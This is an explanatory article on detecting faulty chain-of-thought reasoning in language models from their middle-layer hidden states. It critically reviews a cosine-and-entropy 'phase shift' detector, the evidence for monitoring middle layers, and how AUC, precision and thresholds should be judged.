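# Detecting derailed chain-of-thought reasoning from a language model's inner layers before a wrong answer appears

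## What does it mean to catch a reasoning error from inside the model?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. On problems that take several steps, most current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because each new token depends on the tokens before it, a model that makes a mistake partway through tends to build on it, and the text often stays fluent and orderly all the way to a wrong answer. A line of research, mostly from 2025 and 2026, tries to detect such failures from the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, early enough for a person or program to stop the model, take it back a few steps or restart it.

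Nearly all the experiments use small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and nearly all use mathematics problems. Both choices are practical, because outsiders cannot read the internal numbers of a closed commercial model and a program can check a mathematical answer. Few experiments have tested whether the results carry over to the largest models, or to reasoning about law or medicine.

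### A sign error and what follows from it

Suppose the problem is to find the sum of the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The left side factors as (x − 2)(x − 3), so the solutions are 2 and 3 and their sum is 5. In *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) describe how Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B-Instruct began to factor the expression as (x − 2)(x + 3). An attempt with this error might run as follows.

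1. The left side should factor into two brackets.
2. x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x + 3).
3. A product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, so x = 2 or x = −3.
4. The sum of the solutions is 2 + (−3) = −1.

The model then answers −1. Only step 2 contains a mistake, since the two brackets multiply out to x² + x − 6. Step 3 applies a correct rule correctly, and the addition in step 4 is right. Someone who checked each line only against the line before it would object only at step 2. A trace is the full text of such an attempt, and a prefix is the trace up to any point.

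### What there is to read

Language models of this kind are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. For every token the model keeps a list of numbers (4,096 in this model). Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(h(ℓ−1)),

where h(ℓ) is the list after layer ℓ and F is that layer's computation. The final list is therefore the token's starting values plus the sum of what all the layers added. This running list is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token and chooses the next token from those scores. A trace of 500 tokens yields 16,000 hidden states in Llama-3-8B, so a monitor usually reads only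 one layer or a few, often near the middle of the stack.

Layers also draw on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each earlier token, attention uses two vectors, a key and a value, which the model computes from that token's hidden state and stores in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Once the model has written "+ 3", the cache holds keys and values for those tokens at every layer. The computation of every later token can draw on them, which is how the slip in step 2 gets into step 3.

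A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. A list of 4,096 numbers is an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where the same geometry holds. Researchers use cosine similarity to compare the directions of two arrows regardless of their lengths. They multiply the arrows' matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products sum to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and the arrows point nearly the same way. The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (−4, −3) is −0.96, which means they point in nearly opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0 because the arrows are at a right angle. Gupta and Kumar compare the hidden states of consecutive tokens in this way and treat a strongly negative value, which they call a phase shift, as a warning sign. They report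 a value of −0.71 at the faulty bracket.

Most other monitors are probes, small classifiers that take a hidden state as input and predict some property, here whether the reasoning is correct. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. To train one, researchers collect hidden states from many traces, label each trace as right or wrong, and adjust the weights until the predictions fit the labels. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about whether the reasoning is correct, but not that the model uses that information.

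### Why not just read the text?

A second model can check the reasoning as it appears, and any competent checker would find the error in step 2. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes a monitor that runs alongside the main model and judges each step as soon as it is complete. One reason to look inside the model instead is to save computation, since a linear probe needs one weighted sum and a text checker needs another language model. Another is timing, since the hidden state exists before the model has settled on "+" or "−", while the text shows only the sign it chose. The text may also leave out information. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares a probe with a classifier that works from the words of the first reasoning step, and argues that the hidden states contain evidence of failure that the words lack. That classifier relies on word frequencies and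 cannot check algebra, so the comparison is a weak test of what the text reveals. Monitors that review a model's actions and reasoning text may also become less reliable. Pre-deployment tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

So far the measured advantage over text is modest. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a classifier that used eleven simple text features, such as the number and length of sentences. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong trace gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct one. The probe reached 0.81 and the text classifier 0.77 or 0.78, depending on the size of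 the model. The gap was real but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would be worth counting.

### Three meanings of "derailed"

Papers in this field use similar words but try to detect different things. A derailed trace may be one that will end in a wrong answer, one that already contains a wrong step, or one from which the model can no longer reach the right answer.

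The correctness of the final answer is the easiest target to label, because a program can compare the answer with the known solution. But this label describes the whole trace, so a monitor that runs at step 1 can only forecast it. The forecast can be very accurate even before the model has made an error. If a model fails a factoring problem in 95 of 100 attempts, a monitor that predicts failure from the problem statement alone will be right about 95% of the time without having detected any error.

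The standard reference for locating the first wrong step is *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 solutions that mathematicians marked by hand. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked the annotators to identify the earliest step with an error, whether a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misapplied concept or a missing condition. They did not ask for judgments on later steps, because people can reasonably disagree about whether to call a step correct when it works properly from a wrong value, as steps 3 and 4 of the example do. The first wrong step in the example is step 2.

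To find the unrecoverable step, Subhnil and colleagues cut a trace off at successive points, let the model continue several times from each, and count how often it reaches the right answer. The trace becomes unrecoverable at the first step where that rate falls to 10 percent or less and stays there for the rest of the trace. In an invented example, 90 of 100 continuations reach the right answer, 5, when the trace is cut after step 1. That number falls to 40 after step 2, 30 after step 3 and 4 after step 4. The unrecoverable step is then step 4, two steps after the mistake. The model could still recover in between because it sometimes checks its solutions. Putting x = −3 back into the equation gives 9 + 15 + 6 = 30 instead of 0, which would reveal the mistake, but the model seldom checks once it has written the sum of the solutions. If a model never checked, the rate would collapse at step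 2, and the mistake itself would be the unrecoverable step.

Published data fit the idea that the first error and the unrecoverable step often occur at different points in a trace. Zheng and colleagues found that many first errors fall within the first few steps of a solution, while Subhnil and colleagues put the median unrecoverable step 70 to 75 percent of the way through. These figures come from different models and problems, so they do not measure the gap within any one trace.

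A wrong step can also leave the final answer correct. If the question asked for the sum of the squares of the solutions, the faulty factoring would give 4 + 9 = 13, which is correct. This is common on hard problems. Among solutions that reached the right answer, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, 18.8 percent on the competition problems of MATH, and 51.8 percent on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. A monitor that detected wrong steps perfectly would therefore flag about half of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers, and scoring it by final answers would count those flags as false alarms.

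How often models recover from an error depends on where it came from. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four models. On grade-school problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases without correcting the mistake in their reasoning. A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, more often corrected the mistake explicitly. The models rarely recovered from wrong conclusions they had reached on their own. The smallest DeepSeek model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning but then gave a right answer in 1.9 percent of traces, while both were wrong in 15.6 percent. The other models recovered this way even more rarely. This count excludes mistakes that a model corrected before it finished reasoning. Still, a planted mistake is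 often one that the model would not have made and can easily correct, so recovery rates from planted errors probably overstate how well it recovers from its own. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) also concludes that self-correction is overstated, and finds that recovering from an early mistake is harder on more complex problems.

### What "before a wrong answer appears" requires

An online monitor runs while the model writes and can use only the prefix. A post-hoc monitor reads the finished trace, which in the example includes the answer −1. It is easy to build a post-hoc monitor by accident. A score such as the lowest cosine similarity anywhere in the trace is post-hoc, because nobody can compute it until the trace ends. Even a test on prefixes can depend on the trace's full length. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) evaluates a text-based detector at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of each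 trace. The detector's input at each point is a true prefix, but a monitor in use could not identify the 25 percent mark, because the trace's final length would still be unknown.

The alarm threshold, the score at which a monitor raises an alarm, must also be fixed in advance. A researcher who chooses it after seeing which traces failed will get results that no user could reproduce. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) sets the threshold on one batch of responses, limiting the share of healthy responses that may trigger an alarm, and keeps it unchanged for the test batch. Counting whole responses matters because a monitor that checks every token has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. With a false-alarm probability of 0.1 percent per token and independent errors, it would interrupt 39 percent of healthy 500-token responses.

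The alarm also has to come early enough to act on. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* measures how far the first alarm falls before or after the start of the failure, and compares the result with alarms placed at random, some of which will come early by chance. How early the alarm must come depends on the response. An alarm at step 4 of the example still works if the plan is to go back and rewrite, although this discards most of the trace. If the model is left to continue in case it corrects the error itself, the alarm has to come before the unrecoverable step.

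Correcting the error is a separate task, because an alarm at the faulty bracket doesn't show that the plus should be a minus. The simplest responses are to abandon the attempt, start a fresh one, or hand the problem to a person or a stronger model. A more ambitious response is rollback, which restores the key-value cache to its state at an earlier token and generates again from there. Rollback alone may achieve nothing, because a model that always picks the highest-scoring token will write the same plus sign again. Gupta and Kumar therefore combine it with steering, which replaces the hidden state h with h + αv during generation, where the vector v sets the direction of the push and α its strength. A common way to compute v, which Phan and colleagues use, is to average the hidden states from each of two kinds of run and subtract one average from the other. Steering requires more than detection,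 because any reliable sign of trouble is enough for an alarm, while v has to push the model towards the right continuation. In Gupta and Kumar's experiments, the layer that gave the best alarm was a poor place to apply the correction.

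## How does a monitor turn the direction of a middle layer into an alarm?

Gupta and Kumar's detector needs no trained classifier. At every token, it takes the hidden state after layer 16 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 32 layers and computes two numbers: the state's cosine similarity to the previous token's hidden state, and how undecided the model would be if it had to choose the next token at that layer. It raises an alarm when both numbers cross fixed thresholds. The paper dates from April 2026, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists it for 2026 without giving a track or workshop.

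### The cosine gate

Call the layer-16 hidden state at generation step t h_t. Dividing it by its length leaves a vector of length 1 that keeps only the direction:

v_t = h_t / ‖h_t‖

Because both vectors have length 1, their cosine similarity is simply the sum of the products of their entries:

c_t = v_t · v_(t−1)

Gupta and Kumar call a step a phase shift when c_t falls below −0.6, a cosine that corresponds to an angle of about 127 degrees. The first token has no predecessor, so the program compares its state with a vector of zeros, gets a cosine of 0 and raises no alarm.

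The program reads h_t before adding token t to the trace, so it can withhold a suspect token instead of deleting it later.

The formula for v_t compares the directions of successive hidden states. Gupta and Kumar call this a "directional velocity" and describe a phase shift as the representation moving the opposite way from the step before, but a velocity would be the difference between one state and the next. Suppose three successive states are (3, 4), (4, 3) and (3, 4). The movement is (1, −1) and then (−1, 1), a complete reversal, yet the cosine between neighbouring states is 0.96 both times, so hidden states can reverse course without triggering this detector.

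### The entropy gate

Neighbouring tokens can point in different directions for innocent reasons. A comma after a number, or the symbol that opens a formula, does a different job from the token before it. Gupta and Kumar therefore add a second condition. They multiply h_t by the unembedding matrix W_U, the weights that the model normally applies after its last layer to score every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_j that add up to 1. The entropy of those probabilities is

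H_t = −Σ p_j log p_j

The alarm requires both c_t < −0.6 and H_t > 2.5. The entropy H_t is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, an even choice among n tokens has an entropy of log n, so the threshold of 2.5 corresponds to an even choice among about 12 tokens.

The entropy gate ignores phase shifts with entropy below the threshold because 78 percent of them occurred during correct reasoning, when the model was writing a near-certain token such as punctuation or a formula delimiter. Gupta and Kumar report that the gate raised precision, the share of flagged traces that are wrong, from 0.622 to 0.784. It also discards some good warnings, since the other 22 percent of low-entropy shifts did not occur during correct reasoning. That share is too large to fit a lemma in their appendix, which puts the probability of an error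 at such a shift below "some small ε".

The factoring example from the previous section passes both gates. At the 47th generated token, 53 percent of the way through, the model was starting to write (x − 2)(x + 3). The cosine was −0.71, an angle of about 135 degrees, and the entropy was 2.8, roughly an even choice among 16 tokens. Both values cross their thresholds, so the detector raised an alarm. If the same turn had come at a comma with an entropy of 0.4, the detector would not have interrupted the model. In another example, the cosine was −0.68 when the model wrote that 4⁶, or 4,096, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7 (the remainder is 1). Gupta and Kumar took both examples from problems on which their method turned a wrong answer into a right one, so the examples illustrate the mechanism but can't show how often it works.

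Applying W_U to a middle layer is called the logit lens, and Gupta and Kumar's formula omits the normalisation that usually comes first. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens on the same Llama model to detect factual errors. It passes the hidden state through the model's final normalisation, which rescales it to a standard size, and then multiplies by W_U. Without this step, a shorter hidden state gives smaller scores, and smaller scores give flatter probabilities. Two tokens with scores of 4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.09, but if the hidden state shrinks without changing direction and the scores fall to 1 and 0, the entropy rises to 0.58. If the code follows the printed formula, H_t depends on the length of the layer-16 state as well as its direction, and anyone who reproduces the detector with the standard logit lens would need to set the threshold again.

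It is also unclear how much a threshold of 2.5 filters at this depth. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025) traced logit-lens entropy through twelve models in *Entropy-Lens*. In the Llama family, entropy started low, rose to a long plateau and fell only towards the end. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes a sharp drop in the later layers. A comma that the last layer predicts with near certainty may therefore still have high entropy at layer 16 and pass a gate meant to stop it. The gate evidently stops something, since precision changed. But accuracy hardly changed when Gupta and Kumar varied the threshold between 2.0 and 3.0, which is what we would expect if few phase shifts have entropies in that range.

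### How the thresholds were chosen

Gupta and Kumar ran a grid search on 100 problems separate from the test set. They tried cosine thresholds of −0.3, −0.45, −0.6 and −0.75, entropy thresholds from 1.5 to 3.0, layers 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and several steering strengths. They chose the combination that produced the most correct answers after the full procedure of alarm, rollback and steering. The thresholds are therefore tuned to that procedure, and someone who only wants a warning has no reason to expect the chosen cosine threshold of −0.6 to be the best cutoff.

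With the other settings at their best values, accuracy was 36.2 percent with a cutoff of −0.3, 40.1 percent at −0.45, 44.3 percent at −0.6 and 41.8 percent at −0.75. Gupta and Kumar explain the pattern by saying that loose cutoffs interrupt too much sound reasoning and strict ones miss most errors. The pattern is plausible, but the gap between −0.6 and −0.75 is two or three problems in 100. A single run over 100 problems can give only whole percentages, so these figures must average several runs or come from more than the stated 100 problems.

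### Why read the middle of the network?

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) gives the usual argument for monitoring the middle layers. Early layers group tokens by their surface form, and late layers work on the next token. Hidden states in the middle layers depend less on the exact wording. A wrong sign is an error of meaning, so a monitor should work best where spelling and next-word choice interfere least.

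Two studies support parts of this picture. *TokDrift* (2025) compared a model's hidden states before and after superficial changes to code, such as spacing. For most changes, the hidden states of the two versions were most similar in the middle layers and less similar in the last. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, toward the last layers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the distances between hidden states increasingly mirror differences between next-token predictions. This would be a problem for a detector that compares the hidden states of neighbouring tokens, because the expected next word changes at almost every token in ordinary text. A wide angle in a late layer may reflect only that change.

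Comparing classifiers across layers gives more direct evidence for monitoring the middle ones. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction*, linear probes that separated right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions did best at layers 13 to 16 of a 32-layer model, whichever question set the researchers trained them on. Gupta and Kumar also found that a middle band, layers 8 to 18, worked best when they tested all 32 layers.

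The middle layers are not always the most informative. Yang and colleagues scored each layer's entropy separately and found that the best layer depended on both the model and the questions. It was an early or middle layer for some tasks in which the model answers from a supplied text, but a layer near the end for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The middle is a sensible place to start searching, but the search has to be repeated for each new model or task.

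Middle layers also reflect grammar. In *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete* (ICML 2026), Gupta and Kumar looked for distinct stages of reasoning in the layer-16 hidden states of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. (These "phases" are stretches of a solution, unrelated to phase shifts.) They used 997 traces of mathematics problems to fit a statistical model that switches between a small number of states. The inferred states followed the position in the trace and the type of token, and bore almost no relation to the stages of reasoning. If token type shapes layer 16 this strongly, the cosine between neighbouring tokens partly measures grammar, which fits the finding that many phase shifts happen at punctuation during sound reasoning.

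### Does a phase shift prove an error?

Gupta and Kumar offer a theoretical argument that it nearly does. Their proposition states that after a phase shift the probability of an error is at least

1 − e^(−dτ²/2)

where d is the number of entries in the hidden state and τ is the size of the cosine threshold. With d = 4,096 and τ = 0.6, the exponent is −737.28 and the exponential is about 10⁻³²⁰. They conclude that any observed phase shift is "overwhelmingly likely" to be an error.

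The exponential comes from the fact that in a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. Their cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Here that is 1/64, or 0.016. A cosine of −0.6 is 38 standard deviations below the average, and the formula gives an upper limit on how often random directions get that far apart.

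But the proposition needs the probability of an error given a shift, and the geometry supplies at most the probability of a shift given correct reasoning. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(error | shift) = P(shift | error) P(error) / [P(shift | error) P(error) + P(shift | correct) P(correct)]

The proof does not cover P(shift | error). If hidden states also pointed in random directions when the reasoning was faulty, a shift would have the same tiny probability with or without an error, and that number would cancel out of the fraction. The probability of an error after a shift would then equal P(error), so the alarm would be useless.

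Random directions describe these hidden states poorly. If the assumption held, nobody would ever see a phase shift, yet Gupta and Kumar's detector fired on 62 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. They also assume that the states of correct reasoning form a geodesically convex region on the sphere of directions, meaning that the shortest path between any two points in the region stays inside it. This assumption doesn't help either, because a large turn need not leave such a region. An open half of the sphere, for example, is geodesically convex and contains pairs of directions with cosines close to −1.

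Their measurements contradict the conclusion directly. On 200 held-out problems the full detector flagged 40 of the 150 wrong traces and 11 of the 50 correct ones. Putting these rates into Bayes' rule gives

(0.267 × 0.75) / (0.267 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.25) = 0.78

so the alarm moved the probability of a wrong answer from 75 percent to 78 percent. A defender could reply that some of the 11 correct traces may have contained a wrong step that happened not to affect the answer, which is common enough on MATH problems. That would not rescue the proposition, which covers every phase shift regardless of entropy, including the low-entropy ones that Gupta and Kumar themselves mostly assign to correct reasoning. The cosine gate alone had a precision of 0.622. If that figure comes from the same 200 problems, flagging traces at random would have done better.

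### How often do neighbouring hidden states point apart?

A threshold of −0.6 makes sense only if neighbouring states sometimes reach it, and in many models they probably can't. Hidden states tend to be anisotropic, meaning they crowd into a narrow cone around a common direction. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured the cosine between random pairs of hidden states in six representative models. The average ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 and was highest in Qwen3-8B.

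A rough calculation shows that this can stop the detector from ever raising an alarm. Suppose each hidden state is a unit vector made of a shared part and an individual part at right angles to it, with the shared part making up a fraction s of the squared length. The average cosine between states is then s, because the individual parts cancel out on average. The cosine is lowest when two individual parts are exact opposites, where it equals s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. This minimum is 0.8 for s = 0.9 and 0.98 for s = 0.99, far above the detector's fixed threshold of −0.6, so the detector would never raise an alarm however badly the reasoning went. The threshold therefore cannot carry over to a strongly anisotropic model, although Gupta and Kumar call their method model-agnostic. One remedy would be to subtract the average hidden state first, since earlier work cited by Holmström and colleagues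 found that this removes much of the shared direction.

Llama 3 8B appears to be a milder case. In *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) studied the base version on 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Within an ordinary text, the average cosine between tokens was close to zero and rose towards the last layers. Negative cosines are therefore possible in this model, but their range shrinks quickly as s rises. At an s of only 0.2, the lowest value the rough calculation allows is −0.6, which is the alarm threshold.

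Such averages cover all pairs of tokens, while a detector depends on rare extremes between neighbouring tokens. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) gives indirect evidence of how rare these extremes might be. It compared what adjacent layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream on different tokens. The cosines averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the spread of random directions. Even when a layer partly undid what the previous layer had added on the same token, most cosines were between −0.15 and −0.25. Whole hidden states may not behave like single additions, but −0.6 is extreme compared with these values.

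Gupta and Kumar nevertheless report many such turns. In their validation runs, the detector fired on 84 percent of problems with the threshold at −0.3, on 44 percent at −0.75 and on 27 percent at −0.9, where two neighbouring states point in nearly opposite directions. A single sign error seems unlikely to cause such a reversal in a vector that also encodes the topic, the notation and the rest of the problem.

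A few dominant entries could be responsible for a strongly negative cosine. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) measured how much each of the 768 entries contributes to the average cosine in older models such as BERT and GPT-2. In one layer, a single entry contributed 88 percent. When one entry is that large, flipping its sign can make the cosine strongly negative even if the other entries don't change. For example, if a state's largest entry is 10 and its remaining entries have a combined length of 3, flipping the sign of the large entry alone gives a cosine of (−100 + 9)/109, or −0.83.

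Punctuation may have a similar effect. Shin, Oh and Oh (2025), in *OrthoRank*, studied the attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. The sink is usually the first token of a text, but in some models full stops and line breaks also act as sinks. In the models they plotted, the sink's direction separated sharply from those of other tokens in an early layer. A full stop or line break that became a sink in the middle of a solution could therefore produce a sudden turn with no error nearby.

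Two of Gupta and Kumar's results are also hard to reconcile with the rest. The detector fired on 62 percent of the 500 test problems but on only 51 of the 200 held-out problems (25.5 percent), which also came from MATH-500. The first alarm in a trace comes before any steering, so the two rates should be close. And in a sweep over 200 generations, no step had a cosine below even −0.45 at any layer outside 8 to 16. Layer 17's hidden state is layer 16's plus an update, and Shin and colleagues found that a token's states in adjacent layers are usually very similar. If each state had a cosine of 0.95 with its value one layer earlier, two states with a cosine of −0.9 in layer 16 could rise no higher than about −0.47 in layer 17, which is still below −0.45. Layer 17 would have to make large corrections every time for the turns to disappear.

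Histograms of c_t at layers 15, 16 and 17 would settle most of these doubts if they marked the token type and were plotted both with and without the average state subtracted. Making them requires only the open model and a few hundred traces.

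## How is detection quality measured, and what do the reported figures show?

Most papers in this field summarize a detector's performance by its AUC. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. A tie counts as half. A score that ranks every wrong trace above every correct one has an AUC of 1, and a score unrelated to correctness has an AUC of about 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank correct traces above wrong ones.

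### An AUC worked out by hand

When Gupta and Kumar compared layers, they scored each trace by the lowest cosine similarity between neighbouring hidden states in it. Reversing the sign gives an alarm score that is higher for more suspicious traces. The table below shows six invented traces, sorted by that score. The last two columns give the recall and false-positive rate of a monitor whose threshold is just below the score in that row.

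| Trace | Lowest cosine | Alarm score | Answer | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.72 | 0.72 | wrong | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | −0.61 | 0.61 | correct | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C | −0.55 | 0.55 | wrong | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| D | −0.31 | 0.31 | wrong | 1 | 1/3 |
| E | −0.28 | 0.28 | correct | 1 | 2/3 |
| F | −0.20 | 0.20 | correct | 1 | 1 |

Three wrong traces (A, C and D) and three correct ones (B, E and F) make nine pairs of one wrong and one correct trace. A scores higher than all three correct traces, while C and D each score higher than E and F but lower than B. The wrong trace therefore scores higher in 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.78.

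The name is short for "area under the curve", and measuring that area is another way to get the same number. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls, with both starting at zero. Between false-positive rates of 0 and 1/3, the curve has a height of 1/3, which gives an area of 1/9. Between 1/3 and 1, it has a height of 1, which gives an area of 2/3. The total is again 7/9.

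### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a monitor in use has only one. With a threshold of 0.6, the monitor in the example flags A and B, which is one of the three wrong traces and one of the three correct ones. Because it flags both kinds at the same rate, its alarm doesn't help tell them apart, even though the AUC is 0.78. A threshold of 0.3 would flag all three wrong traces and still only one correct trace.

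Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues describe this problem in a different prediction task in an Alignment Forum post. They asked the language model GPT-5.2 to read partial traces and score how likely the reasoning was to end within 100 tokens. The scores ranked the traces somewhat better than chance, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.62. But with thresholds tuned on separate data, GPT-5.2 predicted a stop for 67 to 76 percent of traces, when the true share was 50 percent.

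The AUC also stays the same when correct traces become more common, because it only compares pairs, but precision falls. At a threshold of 0.3, three of the four alarms in the example are right. With ten copies of each correct trace, the same threshold would give three true alarms and ten false ones.

A good ranking also does not make the scores usable as probabilities. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged, so the AUC does not show whether a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of error. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, combined six confidence signals into one score and tested it across families of models. The score mostly kept its ability to rank, with AUCs of 0.806 to 0.864 in five of six transfers, but its probabilities became less accurate. When Althoubi applied a score fitted on Gemma-3 models to Olmo-3 models, the average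 gap between predicted and actual success rates was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo-3 itself. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore raise far too many or too few alarms on another.

A detector's AUC depends on the labels it is tested against, as well as on its scores. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems of two to four steps and trained linear probes on five small models. The probes separated corrupted from clean contexts with AUCs above 0.98, but they were near chance at separating corrupted problems the model then got wrong from those on which it recovered. Reporting that these probes detect errors with an AUC of 0.98 would be accurate but would mislead anyone deciding whether to stop the model.

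### The sweep over 32 layers

Gupta and Kumar recorded all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct during 200 ordinary generations and computed an AUC for each layer. The table shows the AUCs for a selection of layers.

| Layer | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 23 | 30 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.502 | 0.558 | 0.678 | 0.706 | 0.718 | 0.652 | 0.603 | 0.523 | 0.597 | 0.447 |

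The AUC starts at chance, climbs to a peak at layer 14 and falls away again. How much of this is noise depends on the number of traces of each sort. The sweep's figures for the layer-16 alarm match those of a set with 150 wrong and 50 correct traces, so that is probably the split here too. A standard approximation for the standard error of an AUC of size A, with m wrong and n correct traces, is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

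where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With m = 150 and n = 50, the standard error is 0.038 at layer 14 and 0.042 at layer 16. The 95 percent intervals run from about 0.64 to 0.79 and from 0.57 to 0.73. Both exclude 0.5, so the lowest cosine in the middle layers does have some relation to the final answer. The 0.447 at layer 31 is only about one standard error below 0.5 and gives no reason to think that the score really works backwards there.

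The 0.066 gap in AUC between layers 14 and 16 matters more, because Gupta and Kumar argue that the best layer for detection is not the best one for correction. Both AUCs come from the same 200 traces, and a trace that is easy to classify at one layer is probably easy at the other, so much of the error is shared. A paired test accounts for this by repeatedly sampling the traces, with repeats allowed, and computing both AUCs on each sample. If the errors at the two layers have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the gap is 0.026 and the gap is 2.6 standard errors. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.6 standard errors, which would not normally count as a finding. If the AUCs had come from separate sets of traces, the standard error would be 0.057 and the gap could easily be chance. Gupta and Kumar publish the AUCs without confidence intervals or a paired test.

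Even a paired test would need a correction, because layer 14 was picked for having the highest AUC of the 32 layers, and the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high. Layers 8 to 15 all have AUCs between 0.678 and 0.718, with an average of 0.696. Suppose that all eight have a true AUC of 0.70. The best of the eight would then be about 0.05 too high on average if their errors were independent, and about 0.02 too high if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. So 0.70 is a safer estimate of this score's AUC than 0.718, and the data are weak evidence that layer 14 is better than its neighbours.

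A cleaner procedure chooses the layer on one set of problems and measures the AUC on another. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* did this with trained probes, using 100 problems to choose the layer and 200 to evaluate it. The AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.724 for one small Qwen model but rose from 0.703 to 0.811 for a Llama model. With so few problems, noise can be as large as the bias from choosing the best-scoring layer.

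The sweep also shows that scores can rank traces better than chance without triggering an alarm. At layer 17 the AUC was 0.630, but a detector with the usual cutoff of −0.6 would have flagged no traces, because no cosine there was that low.

### The alarm at its chosen threshold

The full detector, with both its cosine and entropy gates, gave these counts on the 200 held-out problems.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
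|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Correct answer | 11 | 39 | 50 |
| Total | 51 | 149 | 200 |

The detector's precision was 0.784, barely above the 75 percent of all traces that were wrong, although Gupta and Kumar call the design "high-precision, low-recall". Of the 51 traces it flagged, 40 were wrong. A random sample of 51 would contain 38.25 wrong traces on average, and at least 40 about one time in three.

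The detector flagged 26.7 percent of wrong traces and 22 percent of correct ones. The difference is 4.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about −9 to +18, so these rates also do not show that the alarm performs better than chance. If the true rates match the observed ones, a test would need roughly 3,400 traces to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For an alarm that is either on or off, the AUC is (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2, which here is 0.52. The AUC of 0.652 in the sweep is for the lowest cosine alone, not for this alarm.

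Gupta and Kumar also report an F1 of 0.398. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a monitor that flagged every trace would score 0.857 on these problems. On a model that seldom fails, the alarm would look much worse. The reasoning models in Althoubi's study answered about 95 percent of the MATH-500 problems correctly. With the same recall and false-positive rate and only 5 percent of traces wrong, precision would be

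(0.267 × 0.05) / (0.267 × 0.05 + 0.22 × 0.95) = 0.06

so about 16 of every 17 alarms would be false.

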